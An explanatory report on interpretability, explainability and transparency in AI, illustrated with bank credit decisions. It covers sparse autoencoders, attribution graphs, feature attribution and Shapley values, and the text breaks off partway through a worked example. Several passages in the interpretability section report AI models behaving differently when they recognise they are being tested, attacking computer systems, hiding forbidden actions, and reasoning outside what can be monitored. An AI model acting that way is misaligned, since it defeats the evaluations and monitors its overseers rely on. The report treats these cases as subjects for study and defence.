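# Interpretability, Explainability and Transparency as Separate but Connected Risks in AI Systems

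## What the three words mean and why they appear in lists of AI risks

Interpretability, explainability and transparency are three properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, each concerning something people can or cannot find out about it. Published lists of AI risks often include the lack of these properties, alongside entries such as discrimination, fraud and cyberattack. The three properties differ in who is asking about the system and what would count as an answer, although the words overlap in ordinary speech and much technical writing treats them as synonyms.

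Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a neural network gave her application a low score. An engineer at the bank wants to know how the network got from her application to that score. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down and whether she can do anything about it. A regulator wants to know what the bank has disclosed about the system as a whole, including which data went into it, how often it errs and who checks it. Such situations are ordinary. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

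The engineer is asking about interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. The applicant is asking about explainability, the degree to which someone can give reasons for a system's outputs in a form that a particular audience can understand and use. The regulator is asking about transparency, the degree to which information about a system, how it was made and how it is used is available to those with an interest in it. Opacity is the general word for the opposite condition, being hard to understand or see into, whatever the cause.

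An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another, and courts have had to address this. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the case of an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, who was refused a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The court said that neither providing the algorithm nor describing every computational step would be enough.

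American credit rules make a similar distinction. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit but, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notes, need not describe how or why a factor it names counted against the applicant. A letter can therefore cite "recent missed payments" without describing the mechanism, meaning the computation inside the model that produced the score. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms as withdrawn since 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the statute.

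None of the definitions above is official. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions, and he treats both "how does the model function?" and "how did this output come about?" as questions of interpretability. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish interpretability from explainability but then use the words interchangeably, as they say most of the literature does. Standards bodies also disagree with one another. The rest of this report uses the definitions above, and a phrase such as "in NIST's sense" marks where a source uses a word differently.

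### Why nobody can read the network

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The bank's engineers start with roughly arbitrary values and feed in a past application whose outcome they know. They compare the model's prediction with that outcome, and a program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over many thousands of past loans. The result is a trained model, with fixed parameters, that the bank can apply to new customers.

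For some models those numbers are readable. Mumuni and Mumuni give the linear model as the standard example:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the score, each x is a fact about the applicant, each k is the weight of that fact, and a₀ is a baseline. If x₁ counts missed payments and k₁ is −40, each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 40 points. A person can follow such a model directly, which makes it inherently interpretable. But Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when two inputs move together, as income and rent tend to, the weights no longer show what each input contributes.

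A neural network puts intermediate steps between the facts and the score. A typical unit in its first layer computes

h = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

and passes the result to the next layer, where other units mix it with the results of their neighbours. A network with 50 inputs, two layers of 200 such units and one output has 50,601 parameters, and by current standards it is tiny. Because each unit returns zero below a certain point, the effect of a missed payment depends on which units are active for this applicant, and that depends on everything else in her form. The same missed payment may sink one application and leave another untouched. No engineer wrote a rule about missed payments, and there is no single parameter to point to as the place where such a rule is stored.

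Mittelstadt notes that a trained model can be a "black box" because the observer has no access to its internals or because they are too complex to understand. The applicant faces both obstacles. The engineer faces only the complexity, since she can print all 50,601 numbers. Publishing them would give the applicant access but would not help the engineer understand them.

### The model and the system around it

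The network that produced the score is only one part of the system the bank used to refuse the loan. The system also includes the credit report and rental records that supply the inputs, the program that turns them into numbers, the cut-off below which the bank says no, the template for the refusal letter, and perhaps a loan officer who can override the decision. A system may also contain several models. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car in which one model marks out lanes and another detects pedestrians. The paper reserves the term "AI application" for something wider than the system, which includes the vehicle and its surroundings.

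The cause of the applicant's refusal may lie outside the network. Someone else's unpaid rent may have ended up in her file, or the bank may have raised its cut-off the week before. Studying the network's parameters would reveal neither. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower's rights after a refusal based on rental history also depend on how the lender obtained the record. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report.

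Interpretability, as defined here, is a property of models, while explainability and transparency are properties of whole systems. An organisation can therefore improve explainability and transparency without changing the model. Schnitzer and colleagues examined the case of a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault capable of starting wildfires. They judged it too opaque for the people who must decide whether to act on an alarm. Their remedy was a dashboard that shows the operator each alarm with the input data behind it. This gives operators more information but does not show how the network weighs the data.

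### How a lack of understanding becomes a risk

Lists of AI risks mix harms, risks and sources of risk. A harm is the injury itself, such as a creditworthy woman going without a loan. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. A source of risk, which safety engineers call a hazard, is anything that could lead to the harm, such as mislabelled training data.

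Opacity is an odd entry under this sorting because it injures people only by making other faults harder to deal with. A network that nobody understands but that scores every applicant correctly injures no one. When a system does have a fault, people who cannot see into it have trouble detecting what is wrong, correcting it, or contesting the results. A fault that wrongly turns away 30 applicants a month affects 60 people if the bank finds it in two months, and 720 if the bank takes two years. *Framing Risk* makes the more modest point that inscrutable systems complicate the measurement of risk. It also cautions that being unmeasurable does not make a risk high or low.

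*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives an example of such a fault, comparing models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One measure of fairness was the favourable-decision rate of a marginalised group divided by that of other applicants. A simple, readable model had an AUC of 0.734 and a fairness ratio of 0.67. A neural network was more accurate, at 0.792, but less fair, at 0.58. The models were not given sensitive attributes, so other inputs must have carried that information. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending in this way.

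Alcarva's result only partly supports the worry about hidden faults. He found the disparity by comparing outcomes across groups, which requires the decisions and the group data but not a view inside the network. He also largely repaired it from outside. Reweighing, which changes how much each past application counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. The readable model was also unfair. For this kind of fault, then, the limiting factor is access to data, which is a matter of transparency. Interpretability matters more for faults that nobody has thought to test for, since a statistical comparison can reveal only the differences it is designed to measure.

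Contesting a decision has different requirements. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) argues that people with "thin files", credit histories too sparse for the usual scoring, need a way to challenge results, because models that draw on other data might serve them better but may also err. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). That should be enough to catch an error such as a stranger's unpaid rent in an applicant's data, but it will help less if the data are right and the model has drawn a bad conclusion from them.

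Before the current systems existed, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argued that a lack of explainability and interpretability can compound other harms and make a model's failures harder to detect. AI ethics and AI safety have since approached this problem differently, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). AI ethics has mostly studied people like the loan applicant, who receive no explanation or one they cannot act on. AI safety has focused more on mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks into parts and steps that people can understand, to help monitor and control what the networks do.

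Experts disagree about whether a lack of interpretability, explainability or transparency deserves its own entry in a risk catalogue, a published list of the ways AI can cause harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from an earlier catalogue, *The AI risk repository* (2024). One of the 24 is "lack of transparency or interpretability", which is defined largely by its consequences: mistrust, difficulty holding anyone accountable, and errors that people can neither identify nor correct. One expert said it was not a meaningful risk in itself because other entries already cover the resulting harm. Another, in effect, treated that link to other harms as the reason to worry, arguing that without interpretability we are "extremely vulnerable to a broader range of risks" because a model can be right for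 the wrong reasons and then fail on unfamiliar cases.

These two experts largely agree about how opacity causes harm. They disagree about whether it should have its own entry in a list of risks. The sceptic has a point, because anyone adding up the entries will count the same wrongly refused loan under both discrimination and opacity. But such lists are also used to assign work, and if opacity is left out, a cause common to many entries may end up with no one responsible for it. A similar dispute has arisen in bank supervision. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets criticised a US bank regulator for being inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, arguing that the category shapes the limits and controls that banks build. Opacity is best listed as a source of risk, which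 is how Schnitzer and colleagues treat it. Their list of 24 hazards has one item for lack of explainability, which they place in the AI system at the modelling stage, and another for poor transparency to end users, which they place in the wider application.

That list separates what the experts' questionnaire had merged. *NIST's AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes two claims that need testing when it calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other". If they are distinct, a system can have one and lack another. The bank, for example, could publish its data sources, error rates and audit results while its own engineers still could not say how the network reaches a score. If they support each other in the strong sense, increasing one increases the others. Disclosure would then help people understand the network, and understanding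 the network would let the bank give the applicant better reasons.

There is some tension between saying that the three properties are separate and saying that they are connected. If they always rose together, a bank could work on whichever was cheapest, and the distinction would have little practical use. If they never did, a regulator who won full disclosure would have gained nothing for the woman with the refusal letter. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, depending on what each property requires in practice.

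## Interpretability: knowing how a model works inside

Interpretability concerns how a model's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. A printout of the bank's network is not enough to understand this. A fair test of the engineer's understanding is whether she can predict what happens when she changes one part. People can make such predictions throughout some models, but only for small parts of others.

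### Lipton's three grades

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets out three grades of interpretability that much later writing uses. Lipton calls them forms of transparency, but they count as interpretability here because all three concern how a model works.

A model is simulatable if a person can use its input and parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it, ideally well enough to prove what training will produce.

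| | Five-node decision tree | Linear model with 10,000 features | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes: two questions at most | Only with days of arithmetic | No |
| Decomposability | Yes, if the inputs have plain meanings | Partly: each weight has a meaning, but a fragile one | Disputed |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes: a program can compare every tree of this size | Yes, given enough data | No |

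A five-node tree has two questions and three outcomes. The bank's tree might ask whether the applicant has missed more than two payments this year and, if not, whether her debts exceed 40% of her income. Anyone can work through this in their head. If the bank replaced the debt question with one about an anonymous composite called "factor 17", a person could still work through the tree but wouldn't know what that question meant. Lipton requires a decomposable model to have understandable inputs, so it seems wrong to treat every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) do.

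The linear model multiplies each of 10,000 facts by a weight and adds up the results. That is about 20,000 operations, or 56 hours at ten seconds each. Whether 56 hours is "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, as Lipton admits. He concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a very large linear model or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a tree with a million outcomes may need only 20 questions to reach any one of them, so a person could easily check a single refusal without ever grasping the whole tree.

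Each weight in a linear model depends on which other features the engineers included, so the weights are less readable than they look. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower a person's risk of flu depending on whether the model also contains indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The linear model's strength is its training, which mathematicians can prove will settle on one solution if there is enough data.

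A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model with 32 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about a thousand years to produce a single token. The model's engineers know the training rule, but Lipton points out that, for neural networks in general, nobody can guarantee in advance that the rule will succeed on a new problem.

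Some later authors have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to how a trained model produces its output, and requires only that a user can inspect the model mathematically. An open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for download, could arguably meet that standard, because anyone can write down every operation between the prompt and the answer. Meeting it would mean little, because users would be in the same position as the engineer with her printout.

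### Functionality and behaviour

Mittelstadt separates a model's functionality, the calculations it performs internally, from its behaviour, the outputs that users and affected people can see. An explanation of functionality describes the general logic by which the model gets from inputs to outputs. An explanation of behaviour identifies what led to a particular output, which he notes does not require the full set of weights and dependencies. For example, the engineer could resubmit the refused application with a higher income and see the score rise past the cut-off. This would teach her something useful about the network's behaviour, but nothing about the units that produced it.

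Mittelstadt counts both functionality and behaviour as interpretability, and also cites a definition on which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict its outputs. This report uses a narrower definition that covers only functionality, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two networks may agree on every application the bank has tried but compute their scores differently, so they may disagree about the next unusual applicant. A loan officer who had watched thousands of decisions might predict both networks well until such an applicant appeared.

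Lipton describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the historical data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that kept their death rate down. Yet the pattern would have scored as correct in accuracy tests on past patients.

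Mittelstadt also distinguishes global understanding, which covers a whole model, from local understanding, which covers a single output or a few. Researchers can study functionality locally by tracing the internal steps behind one answer, although people sometimes equate functionality with the global view. For large models, most of what researchers have achieved is local understanding.

### Building a model that people can follow

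Engineers can try to make a model interpretable by restricting it before they train it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its decision trees, and also tested an algorithm that searches for provably minimal trees and symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that fits the data. Credit scoring has used this approach for years. According to Lipton, the American scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models of this kind.

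Nobody has found a short tree or formula that can translate a contract or write software, so for language models, restriction has to mean something looser than simulatability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models designed much like GPT-2, an early language model, but trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. This gave each neuron, or unit of the network, a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed everything the model could do without and examined what was left.

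One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit, a set of connected parts that together do one job, contained just two ordinary neurons and a step that copies the type of the opening mark from earlier in the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. These results are very strong evidence of how the model does this task, but the task covers only a very small ability.

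OpenAI found that adding more zeros to models of a fixed size made them easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models improved the trade-off. The sparse models were far smaller than frontier models, the most capable of their time, and large parts of them remained uninterpreted. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had seen no sign that inherently interpretable designs would become efficient enough for frontier models.

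### Reverse-engineering a trained network

The alternative, mechanistic interpretability, is to work out what an existing network does. The natural place to start is with single neurons. Researchers show the network many inputs and note which ones activate a given neuron. Early results were discouraging. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several concepts. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described superposition as the obstacle that the team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was concentrating on. If superposition is right, the meaningful units are combinations of neurons, which researchers call features.

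To find features, researchers use sparse dictionary methods, of which the best known is the sparse autoencoder. At any point in a language model, the current state of the computation is a long list of numbers called activations, written here as **a**. The method trains a second, smaller network to rebuild that list as a sum:

**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activations, which serves as one entry in the dictionary. Each f is zero or positive and records how strongly that entry is present, and **b** is a baseline. Training minimises

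‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where **â** is the rebuilt list. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding. The other penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the dictionary has a million entries and only 50 are active for a given word, a person has 50 things to look at. Researchers then read the passages in which an entry is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

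*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared sparse autoencoders applied to trained language models with those applied to models with random parameters. In many settings, the two groups of autoencoders scored about equally well on how accurately they rebuilt the activations and on how interpretable an automatic pipeline judged their features. A random network has learned nothing, so a plausible label or a high score does not by itself show that researchers have found parts the model uses.

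Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took this work further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by looking for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. They used a variant of the dictionary method to replace the model's neurons with 30 million features across all layers. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, discarded the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. They call the result an attribution graph. The graph describes an imperfect stand-in for the model. The stand-in has gaps that the team had to fill with uninterpretable "error nodes", and it reuses the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.

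The graph is therefore only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model while it runs and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained the two-step path, in which "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

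Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. The researchers then replaced the intermediate step on the Dallas prompt by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

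A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot account for that answer, so the swap is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. It does not rule out a memorised link that operates alongside this step. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist, so looking up the state is only part of the mechanism even for this simple question. The swap does not measure how much each contributes when nobody intervenes.

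Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative, with a stated level of uncertainty. The Dallas experiment had such an alternative, the memorised link, but gave no measure of uncertainty about how far the finding extends to other prompts.

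### How much of a frontier model researchers can account for

No single percentage captures how much researchers understand of a model's inner workings, and the available figures look contradictory. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there the findings covered only a small fraction of the mechanism. Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the field can devise. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the units he examined in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained.

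Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, presents his essay as a working hypothesis. He thinks he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. On his account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated functions usually began with one and then acquired related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself" as well. Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

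*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives him some support. In open-weight models, single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These numbers measure different achievements. Cammarata's covers only part of decomposability, and someone could know what every part of a model does without knowing how the parts work together. The figure of a quarter comes from tracing how parts combine to produce one answer. The measures Gao has in mind are much stricter. One of them would replace a model's real activations with the values that the researchers' explanation predicts, then check that the model performs as well as before. Performance would drop if the explanation left out anything important. On present evidence, researchers can say what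 many parts of a large model respond to and can partly trace some of its answers, but they cannot explain any such model as a whole.

Doubts about the usefulness of partial accounts have also grown. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match apparent successes of sparse autoencoders, such as spotting spurious correlations in data.

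By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda and colleagues wrote that ambitious work, including their own, had disappointed them, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach". Dictionary methods left a significant error that showed no sign of disappearing. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret.

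They argued that partial understanding can still be valuable, and gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Their highly incomplete picture of the model was enough to show that the 0% result was wrong.

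Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. It had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while partial explanations are needed more urgently. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

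The team's newer tools give up detail for coverage. Some translate activations into ordinary sentences, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Others, such as the "lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey refined in *Circuits Updates* (2026), list the concepts present at a model's intermediate layers. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

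Gao still defends the older aim. When two hypotheses about a model predict the same outward behaviour, as they may if the model is scheming, only examining its mechanism can show which is right. He also expects an understanding of why a safety method works to carry over better to future models than a fix that only seems to work. He can point to progress. A 2022 account of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen of a model's attention components, each with 64 channels, whereas sparse models now yield circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. But the sparse models were trained from scratch to be easy to read, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method, as Gao partly concedes.

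Nanda and colleagues would judge the ambitious programme by its results on practical tasks, though they do not call it useless. Gao would judge it by increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is complete. The choice between these standards depends largely on whether today's tasks resemble the problems future models will pose, which nobody can yet check.

### Whose understanding counts

Interpretability depends partly on who is trying to understand the model, although it is often described as a property of the model alone. According to *NEWRON* (2021), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive feature of the model and explainability as something active. Yet their definition of interpretability still refers to a human's ability to understand, which varies from person to person. For example, an auditor with two weeks to spare could work through a 56-hour calculation,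 but a busy loan officer could not.

Lipton argues that disagreement about what counts as reasonable can span only a few orders of magnitude, because all human minds have narrow limits. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) takes the same view. The argument is convincing at the extremes, since nobody can simulate a large language model and almost anybody can simulate a five-node tree. It is less helpful for models in between, which include most of those that banks and hospitals might consider building.

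Attempts to measure interpretability also suggest that it depends on the observer. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it by showing people formulas, asking multiple-choice questions about the formulas' outputs and counting the correct answers. A different group of people could have produced a different score for the same formula.

How much of a model people can understand also depends on their tools. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku of little use until they built an interactive display for exploring them. With the display, a trained person could sometimes identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, though the model's parameters had not changed.

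Even so, the model itself limits how much an observer can understand, regardless of effort. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, seemed interpretable when researchers first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. He credits part of the change to better tools, but the redesign also mattered.

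Interpretability is therefore best treated as a relation between a model and a group of people with certain skills, tools and time. Someone who calls a credit model interpretable should be able to say who has understood it, how long that took and how they checked. Interpretability is still distinct from explainability, even though the engineer and the applicant are both observers, because a more skilled engineer will not necessarily give the applicant reasons she can use.

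AI systems are beginning to do some of the observing. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose which neurons to examine, and Nanda and colleagues report that agents can now carry out some investigations. Using agents may be the only practical way to study billions of parameters. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that people can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb more detail about the world than one person can hold. If an agent could trace every circuit in a model but no person could follow its account, the model would still be uninterpretable in the sense used here, and the engineer would have to trust the agent.

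## Explainability: giving a person reasons for an output

An output is explainable to someone if they can be given an account of it that they can understand and use. An engineer who could trace every step of the bank's model might still have nothing useful to tell the woman who was refused.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, use a linear model, the simplest kind, to show how much the audience matters. A reasonably skilled person can follow it without help, but its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. If a tool identifies the weights that affected her result and puts them into words, the model becomes explainable to her too. Gyevnar and colleagues require the system to generate this account automatically, which seems too narrow, because a loan officer who phones the applicant with true, usable reasons has explained the decision just as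 well.

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, define explainability as giving a targeted audience insights to meet a need. They use "interpretability" for whether those insights make sense to that audience; this report treats this as part of explainability. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, likewise start from what the recipient intends to do with the explanation. For example, an applicant who suspects that the bank has mixed up her file with someone else's needs to know which data it used, but if she accepts the data and wants to reapply, she needs to know what to change.

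### What people ask for

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The finding he stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, the outcome they expected, which Miller calls the foil.

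His example is a program that sorts pictures of small animals. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point to the animal's six legs. A complete account would also have to mention wings, eyes and the lack of a stinger, because bees and flies have six legs too. The foil, here "spider", makes the question easier to answer.

A question is easy to misread when it leaves out the foil, the alternative the person has in mind. "Why was I refused?" might mean "rather than approved", "when my colleague on the same salary got a loan" or "when you lent to me last year". The answer to the first question could be missed payments, the answer to the second could be the colleague's longer credit history, and the answer to the third could be that the bank raised its cut-off last week. A bank that guesses the wrong foil will give the applicant a true answer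 to a question she did not ask. Miller reports that some philosophers deny that every such question has a foil, because people who are merely curious may want the whole causal story, but this applies to few refused borrowers.

Miller also found that people select one or two causes from a great many and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows. He therefore holds that showing someone a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything. People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, which is a problem for credit scoring because a model trained on past loans has learned correlations. A bank may know that people who moved house three times in two years default more often without knowing why, in which case it can truthfully offer only the statistic.

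The explainer and the listener may also want different things. Miller notes that if the goal is to win trust, a convincing explanation could work better than the true one. A bank that wants customers to accept refusals quietly has a motive to give the convincing one.

Miller equates interpretability with explainability and defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. But his findings are a good reason to distinguish the two. If people want a selected, contrastive answer suited to what they know, then someone can understand the whole cause of a decision and still explain it badly.

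### Whether complexity rules out explanation

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) rejects the common complaint that neural networks are too complex to explain. It argues that four established philosophical accounts of scientific explanation all apply to neural networks as well as they do to anything else in science.

On the oldest of these accounts, explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one law-like statement. Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Someone could write down every weight and connection, the numbers that encode one image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and then deduce the classification by arithmetic. The same method would work for a network ten times larger, though the deduction would be longer. Erasmus and colleagues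 argue the same for accounts based on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms. In their view, complexity makes a network's output harder to understand, which depends on the person, but does not prevent it from being explained.

They treat interpretation as a further step, which takes an explanation that someone does not understand and produces another that she does. For a doctor puzzled by a variable called *v*, an interpretation might replace it throughout with "radiologically white tissue". Other interpretations cover only one patient, or replace the network with a simpler function that has similar outputs.

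Erasmus and colleagues use these terms in almost the reverse of the way they are used here. Their "explanation" of a network is close to the engineer's printout with the calculation attached, and their "interpretation" is closer to giving the applicant reasons. To philosophers who think an explanation has to suit its audience, they reply that separating explanation from understanding shows where the difficulty lies. Their usage may be better in philosophy of science, but a deduction with 50,601 parameters does not give someone refused a loan a reason.

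Their argument still matters in practice because it means that a bank cannot claim its model is too complex for any account of a decision to exist. A full account exists, and the difficulty is finding a shorter one that is still true. Erasmus and colleagues add that when a new explanation differs from the original in every part, some special relationship has to hold between the two, or understanding the new one would reveal nothing about the original. Post hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output, have to meet the same condition. The usual kinds are feature attributions, counterfactuals and reasons that the model writes.

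### Feature attribution

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output. For text, software usually shows these scores by highlighting words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute them. One is to delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. Another, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the original. The formula's weights serve as the explanation.

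Shapley values are the method with the clearest mathematics. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's real values and the others have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i switches from its baseline value to its real one. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every possible order of switching the inputs.

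Take a credit model with two inputs. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if she has no past default and 0 if she has one. The score is

f = 1 + 2a + b + 2ab

The last term is an interaction, which adds 2 points only when both conditions hold. Suppose an applicant has both, so she scores 6, and the baseline is someone with neither, who scores 1. There are two orders in which to switch the inputs:

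- If income goes first, it raises the score from 1 to 3, and the clean record then raises it from 3 to 6. Income contributes 2 and the record 3.
- If the record goes first, it raises the score from 1 to 2, and income then raises it from 2 to 6. The record contributes 1 and income 4.

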